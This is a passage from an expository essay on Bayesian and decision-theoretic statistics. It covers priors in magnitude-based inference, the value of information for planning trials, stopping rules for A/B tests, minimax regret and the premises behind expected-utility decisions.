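The other main objection bears directly on expected utility. In *Magnitude-Based Inference is Not Bayesian and is Not a Valid Method*, Sainani, Lohse and colleagues point out that the method's users never choose, justify or vary a prior. Treating a confidence interval as a credible interval amounts to assuming a flat prior. They discuss a stretching study in which muscle torque rose from 91 to 95 newton metres. Under a flat prior, a torque of zero or 1,000 would have been just as likely beforehand. They argue that because most real effects in sport science are small, a flat prior makes interventions look better than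 they are.

Hopkins answers that a realistic, weakly informative prior makes no practical difference at the usual sample sizes, and that more informative priors are hard to justify and can bias the result. A calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose a trial with ten people per group estimates an effect of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.45. Each prior below is centred on zero, and the scores use the straight-line version with a harm factor of 5.

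| Prior | Probability that θ exceeds 0.20 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.04 |

Replacing the flat prior with a weak one barely changes the probability and does not change the decision. A prior that reflects a field where most effects are small reverses the decision. The studies that Lohse and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten people per group, so the choice of prior would often have mattered.

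The 2025 method addresses some of these criticisms by requiring an explicit prior, weakly informative by default, and making clear the values behind each recommendation. Hopkins says that nobody has yet measured its error rates by simulation, but they can be roughly calculated. With a flat prior, ten people per group and no true effect, the band score reaches 1 when the estimate is above about 0.42, which happens in about 18% of trials.

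That rate is high compared with a significance test, which would wrongly find a benefit 2.5% of the time. How much it matters depends on the resources adoption uses. An ineffective warm-up routine wastes a few minutes of training, whereas an ineffective rehabilitation programme uses staff and money that could have helped other patients. For the programme, the hospital should subtract the value of those resources from the score, which raises the estimate it needs before adopting and so lowers the rate.

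## Deciding now or collecting more data

Hopkins's method gave the first warm-up trial a score above his minimum, but he still recommended collecting more data. Waiting for another study is a third action, alongside adopting the programme and keeping usual care. Its expected utility depends on what the study costs and how likely its results are to change the decision.

### The most that information could be worth

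Let g be the net utility of adopting after subtracting all costs. A hospital that decides now gets E[g] if it adopts and zero if it doesn't, so the best it can expect is the larger of the two. If it could learn the true effect first, it would adopt only when g was positive. The difference is the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max(0, g)] − max(0, E[g])

In the imprecise example, with linear utility and a cost of 0.20, g has a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.485. The first term, calculated with a formula like the one for expected harm, is 0.31. Adopting now is worth 0.20, so perfect information would add 0.11 effect units per patient, which is also the expected regret of adopting now. The effect has a 34% chance of being below 0.20, in which case adopting loses 0.32 on average. In the precise example, the EVPI is only 0.008.

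To compare these figures with the price of a study, the hospital has to multiply them by the number of patients the decision affects. Suppose the cost of 0.20 stands for $1,000 per patient, so one effect unit is worth $5,000, and the hospital expects 1,000 more patients. Perfect information is then worth about $550,000 in the imprecise example and $41,000 in the precise one. As *Expected Value of Sample Information* explains, research can be worthwhile only if it costs less than perfect information is worth.

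Weighting harm more heavily can make information much more valuable. In the imprecise example, a harm factor of 5 gives adoption an expected utility of −0.023, so the hospital should keep usual care for now. The EVPI rises from 0.11 to 0.31, because learning the true effect would let the hospital gain from a good programme without risking a bad one. Better evidence can therefore be very valuable even when two actions are almost tied on present evidence.

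A similar calculation shows which unknown to study. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of partial perfect information as the most that research on a single input could be worth. Suppose the hospital is also unsure of the programme's cost, which has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With linear utility, learning the exact cost would be worth less than 0.001 per patient, because only a cost above 0.40 would change the decision. Learning the exact effect would be worth over 100 times as much.

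### The value of a planned study

A real trial leaves some uncertainty, and nobody knows its result in advance. The hospital can still find the trial's value by averaging over the results it might produce, using the nested simulation described earlier. It draws true effects from the current posterior, simulates a trial result for each, and averages the expected utility of the best action after each result. Subtracting the expected utility of the best action now gives the *expected value of sample information*, or EVSI. With a normal posterior and linear utility, the hospital can skip the simulation. A trial with standard error s will move the posterior mean by an unknown amount, and the standard deviation of that movement is

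v = σ² / √(σ² + s²)

Replacing σ with v in the EVPI formula gives the EVSI. The table applies this to the imprecise example, assuming each participant costs $2,000.

| People per group | EVSI per patient | Value for 1,000 patients | Cost of the trial | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.064 | $320,000 | $40,000 | $280,000 |
| 25 | 0.086 | $429,000 | $100,000 | $329,000 |
| 50 | 0.096 | $482,000 | $200,000 | $282,000 |
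| 100 | 0.103 | $513,000 | $400,000 | $113,000 |
| 200 | 0.106 | $530,000 | $800,000 | −$270,000 |

The best trial size is about 25 people per group. A trial of this size has a 32% chance of leading the hospital to reject a programme it would otherwise have adopted. Larger trials cost more but add little, because this one already provides over three-quarters of the value of perfect information.

These figures hold only if no patients need treatment during the trial. If 300 of the 1,000 patients receive usual care while it runs, the hospital loses an expected $1,000 for each of them, and only the other 700 benefit from the results. Waiting is then about $100,000 worse than adopting at once. The two options break even when about 230 patients receive usual care during the trial. If the hospital can easily drop the programme later, it may do better to adopt now and run the trial at the same time.

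A trial can also proceed in small batches. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends stopping when the EVSI of the next batch falls below its cost per patient. This rule can stop a trial too early, because a single batch may be too small to change the decision even when several together could. Suppose a national health service with a million patients faces the precise example. Adding one more person to each group is worth essentially nothing, but adding 25 to each group is worth about $5.3 million and costs $100,000. The health service should therefore compare stopping with adding larger numbers of patients as well as with adding the next batch.

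### A trial for a rare disease

Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, chose a sample size this way for a trial in severe haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder. The trial would compare preventive doses of a clotting factor, tailored to each patient, with treatment only when needed. They valued freedom from joint damage at $400,000 per patient. Earlier evidence suggested that prevention would raise the share of patients without damage by 24 percentage points, worth $96,000 per patient, with a standard deviation of about $50,000. Prevention cost an extra $61,000 per patient.

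They assumed that 4,000 patients would need treatment over 20 years. While the trial was recruiting, one in five patients would join it and the rest would stay on the standard treatment, so each participant recruited left five fewer patients to treat after the trial. The trial cost $1 million plus $5,000 per participant.

| | Best design | Conventional design |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 | 268 |
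| One-sided significance level | 0.356 | 0.025 |
| Expected utility | $141 million | $109 million |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the time the larger trial takes. It uses up 1,340 patients, compared with 230 for the smaller one. With 268 participants, the best significance level would be stricter than 0.025 and would raise expected utility by less than $1 million. Adopting prevention without a trial would be worth about $140 million, so even the best trial adds less than $2 million.

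A significance level of 0.356 means that a treatment with no effect would have a 36% chance of approval. This matters less here because the prior gives a probability of less than 3% to an effect of zero or below. The design therefore depends heavily on the prior, which comes from only 53 patients. If the earlier results were too optimistic, a trial of 46 people would often fail to correct them.

The best design also changes with the size of the patient population. Pearce and colleagues find that if there are fewer than about 3,000 patients, it is better to adopt prevention without a trial. Above that, the best sample size grows roughly with the square root of the population, and the best significance level becomes stricter. They also cite Montazerhodjat and Lo, who found that the best significance level depends on how serious the disease is. It was 0.279 for pancreatic cancer and 0.012 for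 prostate cancer.

### What an "unclear" verdict leaves out

Threshold rules often give a verdict of "unclear" or "undecided", which researchers usually take as a reason to collect more data. The region of practical equivalence gave an undecided verdict in the precise example. But for a hospital with 1,000 patients, another trial with 25 people per group would cost $100,000 and be worth only about $5,300, so the hospital should adopt the programme now. In the imprecise example, a hospital would make the opposite mistake if it followed a rule that requires only a 60% probability of an effect above 0.20. It would adopt the programme at once and forgo a trial with a net gain of $329,000.

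The loss function behind the undecided verdict assigned a fixed loss, such as 0.05, to not deciding. But the loss from waiting depends on the cost of the next study, what patients lose in the meantime, and how much the results are likely to improve the decision, none of which affects a probability cut-off.

Some methods for planning a trial also ignore effect sizes. In *Rethinking Probability of Success as Bayes Utility*, De Santis, Gubbiotti and Mariani (2025) value a planned trial by the expected probability that it will pick the correct hypothesis. Every correct choice is therefore worth 1 and every mistake 0, though they acknowledge that other utility functions are possible. If the mean and standard deviation of g in the imprecise example were both a tenth as large, the chance of a wrong decision now would still be 34%, but perfect information would be worth only a tenth as much.

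*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) tests a rule based on whether more data would change the conclusion. Halfway through a 14-day experiment, the rule calculates the probability that the experiment will succeed by the end. The paper applies it to 345 real experiments from one month and compares it with two other rules.

| Rule at day 7 | Recommended launches | Of these, no success by day 14 |
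|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted early check | 78 | 50 |
| p-value adjusted for early checks | 32 | 17 |
| Predictive probability of success | 26 | 8 |

The predictive rule made the fewest mistaken recommendations, but it ended fewer failing experiments early (156, compared with 185 for the adjusted p-value). The comparison treats the day-14 verdict as correct, although that verdict can also be wrong. A predictive probability only roughly approximates the value of more data, because an unlikely change of verdict may still be very valuable if it would prevent a serious loss.

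### Three stopping rules for online experiments

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows some users the current version of a product and others a new one. Results arrive continuously, so the company can stop at any time and either launch the new version for everyone or keep the old one. Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, objected to stopping on the probability of a mistake because this treats all errors as equally bad. His alternative is *expected-loss stopping*. Launching loses max(−θ, 0) and keeping the old version loses max(θ, 0). The company stops when the smaller of the two expected losses falls below a tolerance ε, and takes that action:

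min(E[max(θ, 0)], E[max(−θ, 0)]) < ε

This smaller loss is the EVPI when utility is linear and launching costs nothing. The company therefore stops collecting data when perfect information would be worth less than ε per user. Stucchio elsewhere calls ε a "threshold of caring", meaning that the company doesn't mind which version it gets if the difference is smaller than ε. But a loss of 0.02 per user matters more to a company with 100 million users than to one with 10,000, and the rule ignores the cost of more data, so the company has to allow for both when it chooses ε.

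Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, compared this rule with others in 10,000 simulated experiments. Outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and the new version either had no effect or raised the average by 0.2. The simulations checked the results after every 50 users per group, up to 5,000.

| Stopping rule | Launches if there is no effect | Launches if the effect is 0.2 | Average users per group if the effect is 0.2 |
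|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss below 0.02 | 49.9% | 95.4% | 85 |
| Probability of a benefit above 95% | 30.3% | 100% | 185 |
| Bayes factor above 20 | 1.9% | 100% | 502 |

**Expected loss.** With the flat prior used here, an estimate of 0.18 after 50 users per group is enough to stop and launch, although there is still an 18% chance that the new version is worse. When there is no effect, the posterior still narrows, and by about 800 users per group the expected loss is below 0.02 whatever the estimate. The company then picks whichever version is ahead, which is the new one half the time.

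The posterior probability rule also uses a flat prior, which makes it identical to a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, repeated at every check. If the two versions were equally good, a single check would wrongly favour the new one 5% of the time. With up to 100 checks, random variation has many more chances to push the probability that the new version is better above 95%.

**Bayes factor.** This rule compares the hypothesis of no effect with a normal prior for the effect, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. When there is no effect, the Bayes factor behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 5%, however often the company checks. The actual rate is lower, partly because about half of the false alarms favour the old version.

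The average of 502 users covers only experiments with a real effect. When there is no effect, more than nine in ten runs of the Bayes factor rule would continue to the limit of 5,000 users per group, unless the company also set a lower threshold for giving up. Expected-loss stopping needs at most about 800. A company that tests many useless changes would therefore need much longer experiments to get the Bayes factor rule's low false-positive rate.

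### When launching has a cost

Schultzberg and Frånberg judged the rules by regret in their fourth simulation. They counted a wrong choice as a loss equal to the size of the effect, and added a fixed loss for every launch, for instance to account for maintaining the new code. Of the simulated changes, 70% had no effect, and the effects of the rest followed a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2.

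When launching was free, expected-loss stopping had the lowest regret. Schultzberg and Frånberg attribute this partly to its speed, but their measure of regret doesn't penalize using more time or data. A more likely explanation is that stricter rules often keep the old version when the new one is slightly better.

Expected-loss stopping launched about 50% of the changes, while a rule requiring a Bayes factor above 2 launched about 18%. The Bayes factor rule had lower regret once a launch cost more than about 0.003, or 2% of the average size of a real effect. This threshold was low because the gap in launch rates implies that expected-loss stopping had an advantage of only about 0.001 per experiment when launches cost nothing. At higher launch costs, rules with a 5% false-positive limit did best.

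Expected-loss stopping left out a cost that the simulation included, so this result isn't evidence against maximising expected utility. Including that cost in g would correct the choice between versions, but the company would also need a smaller tolerance, because with ε at 0.02 an experiment can stop long before the data can distinguish an effect of zero from one of 0.003.

Schultzberg and Frånberg also prove that a threshold on the Bayes factor is the best stopping rule for many kinds of cost, such as a fixed cost for each observation and each wrong decision. They conclude that choosing costs and choosing error rates are largely two ways of specifying the same rule. But the proof assumes that the effect is either zero or one other value. For a continuous range of effects the result is approximate, and they haven't measured how far the threshold rule is from the best rule when the two kinds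 of mistake have different costs.

The best threshold can also be far from 20. In one example, with costs taken from a model of launch decisions, it is about 0.42, so the company should launch even when the data slightly favour no effect. The corresponding limit on the false-positive rate is 1/0.42, which is above 100% and so doesn't restrict the rate.

Both researchers work at Spotify, which tests its products with conventional statistics. Spotify explained in a blog post that supporting two statistical methods would make experiments harder to plan and their results harder to interpret. It also said it wants to avoid launching and maintaining changes that don't improve the service. Given that aim, a launch that brings no improvement counts as a loss, so expected-loss stopping in its original form would be a poor fit.

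### Minimax regret and the A-value

In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) use *minimax regret* to assess the value of further research without a prior. Regret is the size of the effect if the final decision is wrong, plus the cost of any follow-up study. For each decision rule, they find the largest expected regret that any true effect could produce, then choose the rule for which this maximum is smallest.

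Expected regret is highest for moderate effects, because mistakes about tiny effects do little harm and mistakes about huge ones are rare. If a hospital had to decide at once from the sign of an estimate with standard error s, the expected regret would be highest when the true effect was about 0.75s from zero, where it would be 0.17s.

Let X be the estimated effect minus the programme's cost. Under the best rule, the hospital adopts the programme if X/s is above a threshold τ, keeps usual care if X/s is below −τ, and otherwise runs the follow-up study. The threshold falls as the follow-up becomes more expensive, so for a given estimate there is a break-even cost at which the best choice switches from collecting more data to deciding now. Epanomeritakis and Viviano call this cost the *A-value*, short for abstention value.

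Like a p-value, the A-value is higher when the estimate is closer to zero relative to its standard error. But it also grows in proportion to the standard error. Two studies with the same p-value can have very different A-values, because the less precise one could lead to a larger mistake.

Suppose the hospital uses the trial's estimate and standard error as its posterior mean and standard deviation, and the follow-up study would be as precise as the trial. Interpolating between the paper's published values gives A-values for 1,000 patients of about $170,000 in the imprecise example and $8,000 in the precise one. The EVSI of the same follow-up studies is about $297,000 and $6,000, respectively. At $2,000 per participant, the studies would cost about $35,000 and $110,000, so by both methods the hospital should collect more data in the imprecise example and decide now in the precise one.

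The usual cut-off for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, is the best threshold only if an equally precise follow-up costs about 0.15% of the standard error. In the imprecise example, that is about $3,600 for the hospital's 1,000 patients. A hospital that asked for more data after every non-significant result would therefore usually pay too much for the data.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated A-values for 42 evaluations of programmes that give cash to poor households. They measured benefits by household consumption. They assumed that the effects of a $10 million rollout would last for a year and that a follow-up study would be as precise as the original.

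| Break-even cost of a follow-up | Programme's running costs ignored | Running costs included |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $3,468 | $15,669 |
| 75th percentile | $70,644 | $52,637 |
| Mean | $309,487 | $276,364 |

The mean is far above the median because a few imprecise studies have very high A-values. If a follow-up cost $500,000 and running costs were ignored, it would be worthwhile for only three of the 42 programmes. The method assumes that households lose nothing from delay, so even these figures may overstate the case for waiting.

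Picking the study to repeat by p-value alone would often be a mistake. A study in Bangladesh had a p-value of 0.28 and one in Kenya had a p-value of 0.38, but the Bangladeshi standard error was ten times as large. A follow-up was worth up to $198,000 in Bangladesh and up to $30,000 in Kenya. Choosing the study with the larger standard error isn't reliable either. A study in Rwanda was even less precise, but a follow-up there was worth at most $1,332 because the estimate was already far from zero.

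A study in Nepal had the highest A-value, $6.8 million. Its estimate was a $3.9 fall in monthly consumption for every $100 transferred, with a standard error of $37. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also tried a prior fitted to all 42 studies, which implied that a second study this imprecise would have almost no value.

The fitted prior seems more sensible here. At the break-even cost, the worst-case effect for Nepal is about $25 a month for every $100 transferred, or $300 over a year, while the average effect in the fitted prior is about $3 a month. Most of the Nepal A-value therefore comes from guarding against effects that nobody would expect from a cash transfer.

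In simulations based on the 42 studies, choosing follow-ups by A-value generally led to better decisions than choosing them with the fitted prior. But the simulations treated each study's estimate as the true effect, so they counted sampling errors as real differences between programmes. This put the fitted prior at a disadvantage because it discounts noisy estimates.

### What a false-positive rate measures

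Any rule for acting on data has a false-positive rate, including one built to maximise utility. This is the probability of acting when the effect is exactly zero. To work out what false positives cost, a company also needs to know how often changes have no effect and what launching such a change costs.

Suppose 70% of a company's changes have no effect and the rest have an effect of 0.2. The next table combines these proportions with the launch rates from Schultzberg and Frånberg's first simulation. It leaves out the cost of collecting data.

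| Stopping rule | Share of launches with no effect | Average utility if launching is free | Average utility if a launch costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss below 0.02 | 55% | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| Probability of a benefit above 95% | 41% | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Bayes factor above 20 | 4% | 0.060 | 0.044 |

When launching is free, the difference between false-positive rates of 49.9% and 1.9% does not affect utility. The small utility gap between the expected-loss and Bayes factor rules arises entirely because the expected-loss rule misses some real improvements. When a launch costs 0.05, the Bayes factor rule has almost twice the average utility of the expected-loss rule, mostly because it avoids useless launches.

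A false-positive rate is also a poor measure of the risk of serious harm. Expected-loss stopping has a false-positive rate of 49.9%, which is how often it launches a change with no effect. Because it treats the two versions symmetrically, it launches a change with an effect of −0.2 only 4.6% of the time.

The FDA's draft guidance points out that a false positive in a Bayesian analysis is a mistake among the positive conclusions, whereas conventionally it is a positive conclusion when there is no effect. For trials that don't control the conventional error rate, FDA suggests reporting the probability that a positive conclusion is correct, averaged over a prior. The table's first column of figures shows the complement, the share of launches that were mistaken.

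The share of launches with no benefit can reveal a bad prior. Under the 95% rule, the company launches a change only when the posterior probability that it has no benefit is below 5%, yet 41% of its launches have none. If the prior matched the company's real mix of changes, the posterior would be right on average whenever the company stopped, so repeated checking would not cause this discrepancy. The discrepancy comes from the flat prior, which gives no special weight to an effect of zero and treats huge effects as plausible.

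A high false-positive rate may also show that the utility function is incomplete. If a company is unwilling to launch half of its useless changes, it must think that launching them costs something. With a launch cost of 0.05 and a flat prior, it should launch only if the estimate is above 0.05. The estimate for a change with no effect would exceed that threshold 16% of the time with 800 users per group and 2% of the time with 3,200. The larger experiment is worth running only if the better decisions are worth more than the cost of the extra data and the delay.

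## The argument for a continuous utility function, premise by premise

All the comparisons of rules so far use expected utility as the standard, which someone who prefers a threshold may not accept. The argument for averaging a continuous utility function over the posterior has five premises.

1. The analysis should end in a decision.
2. A posterior distribution expresses the uncertainty that matters for the decision.
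3. One numerical curve can express the value of every effect size.
4. The decision-maker should average those values by probability.
5. Value changes smoothly with effect size.

The first four premises lead to expected utility, but they allow any utility function, including a step function. Only the fifth rules out the step function that underlies a threshold rule.

### Premise 1: the analysis should end in a decision

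Many statisticians think that a single study should describe what it found and leave decisions to others. Greenland (2025), in *Statistical methods*, argues that researchers should report accurately how they conducted a study and what they observed, and that anyone making a decision should use all the available evidence, including other studies and meta-analyses. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, argues that only a minority of studies should aim at a formal decision, even if the researchers have a complete loss function. Acting on unstable evidence can waste resources, damage public trust and harm patients.

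A single trial can mislead. Suppose the imprecise and precise examples came from two trials of the same programme, each analysed with a flat prior. With a harm factor of 5 and a cost of 0.20, the imprecise trial alone gives an expected utility of −0.02, so the hospital would keep usual care. The two trials together give a posterior mean of 0.55, a standard deviation of 0.24 and an expected utility of 0.35. Pooling the trials is itself an application of Bayes' theorem, so Greenland's advice to use all the evidence concerns what to put into the calculation and isn't an argument against doing one.

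Hopkins agrees with Greenland that wider deliberation is better when it is available, but replies that practitioners often can't wait for it. An athletic trainer who reads about a new injury-prevention routine has athletes to train today, and will either use the routine or not. Without a formal method, the trainer will still weigh the benefits against the risks, but nobody will be able to examine how they were weighed.

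Waiting for more studies doesn't always help either. Amrhein and Greenland (2022) point out in *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility* that the published literature contains too few statistically non-significant results. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.20, many trials estimate it with a standard error of 0.27, and journals publish only the trials that find a significant benefit. The published estimates will average 0.66, and pooling them will make this overestimate look precise.

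Researchers also can't know whether a scientist, company or government will act on their results, as *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) points out. That is a good reason for researchers to leave their own utilities out of the main results, but the hospital still needs those results in a form it can use. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) notes that research and decision-making usually happen in separate institutions, so planners often see the researchers' inferences but not their data.

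*To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics* (Greenland and Rafi, 2019) discusses a study of antidepressants in pregnancy. The study estimated that the rate of autism was 61% higher among exposed children, with a 95% interval from 0.3% lower to 159% higher, and the researchers concluded that there was no association. Greenland and Rafi stress that other differences between the mothers might explain some or all of the increase. The conclusion "not associated" leaves out the estimate and its interval, which a doctor could still combine with a judgement about that bias and about the harm of leaving depression untreated.

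The first premise is therefore reasonable for the hospital's analysis, though not for every study. Greenland's position does not support threshold rules. He objects to basing a decision on a single statistical dichotomy, partly because the consequences depend on how large the error is likely to be.

### Premise 2: a posterior expresses the relevant uncertainty

The economist Charles Manski accepts Bayesian decisions when the decision-maker has a credible prior, but doubts that decision-makers often have one. In *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (2018), he argues that a prior is a form of knowledge that a doctor may not have. He cites a warning by James Berger, a leading Bayesian, that an analysis can satisfy all the axioms of rationality and still lead to terrible decisions if the prior is inappropriate.

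Manski prefers criteria that give acceptable results whatever the truth is. Suppose a doctor can say only that a patient's risk of a disease is between 20% and 40%. Early treatment would make the disease milder if it developed, and would be better than monitoring if the risk were above 35%.

- A Bayesian doctor uses the mean of a subjective distribution over the range, and treats if that mean is above 35%.
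- *Maximin* picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In this case, the doctor acts as if the risk were 40%, and treats.
- Minimax regret leads the doctor to act as if the risk were 30%, the midpoint, and to monitor the patient.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same case for choosing treatments from trial data. A rule with small maximum regret is close to the best choice whatever the true effect is. Bayesians have long struggled to say which priors are credible.

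However, minimax regret isn't entirely free of priors. Suppose a hospital must decide immediately whether to adopt a free programme, and its only evidence is an estimate with a standard error of 0.27. The minimax-regret rule is to adopt if the estimate is positive. The same rule is best for a Bayesian whose prior puts half its probability on an effect of 0.20 and half on −0.20. This is the *least favourable prior*, the one under which the best rule's expected regret is largest. After an estimate of 0.60, a Bayesian with this prior would assign a probability of about 97% to an effect of 0.20 and none to an effect of 0.60. Nobody would believe those probabilities, although they lead to a sensible choice here.

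*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes a case where the minimax-regret rule withholds a treatment that even a one-sided significance test at the 5% level can favour. The least favourable priors can justify this only by concentrating on effect sizes that the data make highly implausible. A decision-maker who chose the rule before the trial would therefore have good reason to abandon it afterwards. The A-value for the cash-transfer study in Nepal had a similar weakness, because it depended on effects far larger than anyone would expect.

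The case against priors is stronger when the data can't settle a question at all. Suppose the hospital's patients are older than those in the trial, and experts can say only that the benefit will be between 0 and 0.60 smaller for them. Even a huge trial in younger patients wouldn't narrow that range, so a Bayesian's beliefs about the shortfall wouldn't change from the prior. In the precise example, with linear utility and a cost of 0.20, a Bayesian should adopt if the prior mean of the shortfall is below 0.40.

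Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, propose a middle way. They use the worst case for what the data can't reveal, and average over a posterior for what the data can. For each posterior draw of the trial's effect, the hospital calculates the largest possible regret of each action:

- If it adopts, the worst case is a shortfall of 0.60, and the average regret is 0.24.
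- If it keeps usual care, the worst case is no shortfall, and the average regret is 0.41.

The hospital should therefore adopt. It needs a prior only for the trial's effect, where the data can correct it.

When the data do bear on the effect, the hospital can check how strong a prior would have to be to change the decision. Greenland suggests expressing a prior as the result of an imaginary trial. Some researchers have used priors that give a 95% probability to a rate ratio between 0.83 and 1.20. A perfect trial would need 464 cases of the outcome to provide that much information, more than most real trials have.

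In the precise example, with a harm factor of 5 and a cost of 0.20, a prior centred on zero reverses the decision if its standard deviation is below about 0.21. A prior with that standard deviation is equivalent to a trial with 45 people per group that found no difference. The actual trial would have had about 27 per group. A hospital should keep usual care only if its earlier evidence is that strong.

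Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, asks researchers to report whether their decisions change under other priors. Few do even the simpler check of whether the posterior changes. In one review he cites, 88% of 99 applied Bayesian articles didn't examine the influence of the prior.

A wrong model is harder to deal with, and giving up priors doesn't fix it. Rovetta observes that analysts who avoid priors still choose a regression model, which expresses a prior judgement about which assumptions are credible. Minimax regret also requires a list of possible states of the world, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Greenland notes that well-qualified teams have reached conflicting results from the same data. A posterior from one model is therefore usually too narrow, and the hospital should repeat the calculation with other plausible models.

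### Premise 3: one curve can express the values

Coaches, doctors and athletes may disagree about how bad an injury is, and one person's answers may change from day to day. The medical director's earlier answers were consistent with harm factors from 3.7 to 7.4. If the curve is this uncertain, it may seem falsely precise.

The disagreement often doesn't matter. Suppose a coach uses a harm factor of 3 and a doctor uses 7, and both accept a cost of 0.20.

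| Expected utility | Coach, k = 3 | Doctor, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise example | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Imprecise example | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The two people agree about the precise example, so they don't need to settle on a number. They disagree about the imprecise example. Since they share the same posterior, the calculation shows that the disagreement comes from how they weigh harm. More data might resolve it even if neither changes their values.

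Some choices don't require a specific utility curve. One programme has *stochastic dominance* over another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function of a certain kind. When both posteriors are normal, the programme with the higher mean is better under every utility function that always increases and never bends upwards, provided its standard deviation is no larger.

The proof turns the precise posterior, which has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.27, into the imprecise posterior, which has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.485, in two steps. The first step subtracts 0.20 from every effect, which lowers expected utility because the utility function is increasing. The second adds independent random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.40. By Jensen's inequality, this can't raise expected utility if the function never bends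 upwards.

If the two examples were competing programmes with the same cost, the coach and the doctor would therefore both choose the precise one. So would anyone with a larger harm factor, an exponential curve or the director's curve. Someone using a threshold rule could choose the imprecise one. For example, anyone who cared only about exceeding 1.20 would do so, because the probability of an effect above 1.20 is 5.0% in the imprecise example and 1.3% in the precise one.

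Stochastic dominance can't rank the earlier programmes A and B, because B had the higher mean but also the wider posterior. It also can't show that a programme with a normal posterior is better than usual care, whose effect is exactly zero. Such a programme always has some probability of harm, and a large enough harm factor makes usual care the better choice. Dominance can rule out a programme whose mean effect is zero or negative, because nobody with such a utility function should adopt one. For most decisions about adoption, the hospital still has to say roughly how bad harm is.

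A common reply to the whole objection is that a threshold also contains values but leaves them unstated. This is partly right. Requiring a 95% probability leads to the same choices as treating the loss from being wrong as 19 times the gain from being right, so people who use the threshold are making a trade-off even if they don't state it. If they would reject that ratio when asked, they have a reason to change the threshold.

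But this doesn't mean they believe in the ratio. A company may use 95% because a regulator requires it, or because it wants to limit how often it makes false claims. The values behind a threshold can also be stated openly. For example, *GRADE Guidance* (2025) advises guideline panels on using explicit decision thresholds to judge the size of benefits and harms. A threshold rule also needs fewer numbers than a curve, which may make it easier to agree on. But it needs fewer because it gives all benefits above the minimum the same value, so a group that doesn't value those benefits equally has agreed on the wrong numbers.

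### Premise 4: values should be averaged by probability

Some people think that certain harms should never be traded for benefits. Hopkins calls his exception for side effects such as death a *lexicographic* rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words. Safety comes first, and benefits count only when two options are equally safe, just as the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

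Under a strict version, the benefits would almost never affect the choice. Every option, including usual care, carries some risk of death. If one programme's risk were lower by one in a billion, the hospital would have to choose it even if the other would let thousands more patients live at home. The strict rule violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that a small enough chance of the worst outcome is worth taking for something better. Most people accept a small risk of death when they drive to a restaurant.

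A more practical version sets a limit, such as a risk of death of one in 10,000, and ignores smaller risks. That makes other decisions possible, but the limit can still prevent a good one, such as performing an operation that kills two patients in 10,000 and saves 50 others. If the rule instead counts lives saved as part of safety, it is already weighing one patient's death against another's survival.

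A limit is better justified when the people at risk haven't consented to the risk, or when others receive the benefit. An average over patients leaves out whether they consented. A hospital can remove unacceptable actions from its list before it calculates anything, then average the values of the actions that remain.

The philosopher Lara Buchak raises a different objection in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She holds that two people can agree about the probabilities and the value of each outcome, differ in how much they care about the worst outcomes compared with the best, and both be rational. In her theory, the value of an action is the utility of its worst outcome plus each further possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p².

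In the toy case at the start, adopting had utilities of −2.0, 0.2 and 0.8, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its expected utility was 0.06. With r(p) = p², its value is

−2.0 + 0.8² × 2.2 + 0.5² × 0.6 = −0.44

The hospital should then keep usual care. For a normal posterior and linear utility, this r gives μ − σ/√π, the average of the worse of two independent draws from the posterior. This equals 0.13 in the imprecise example and 0.45 in the precise one. With a cost of 0.20, only the precise programme is worth adopting.

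Choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 support Buchak's view. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function can produce both preferences, because the second pair of options is just the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Defenders of expected utility call the combination a mistake, but Buchak regards it as a reasonable concern for the worst that could happen. Making the utility curve steeper for harms can't fully reproduce that concern.

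The difference shrinks for an organisation that makes many decisions. Suppose a health service faces 100 independent choices like the imprecise example and applies r(p) = p² to the total. Good and bad surprises largely cancel, so the deduction falls from 0.27 to 0.027 per programme. Each programme is worth 0.37 and easily justifies its cost. But the patients in one programme share any error in its estimated effect, so that error doesn't cancel across them, and a hospital making a single large decision can still reasonably use Buchak's rule.

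That would change how the hospital uses the curve, but it would still need one. Buchak's theory does make strict thresholds somewhat easier to defend. If acting gains B or loses C, a cautious decision-maker with r(p) = p² should act when

P² > C/(B + C)

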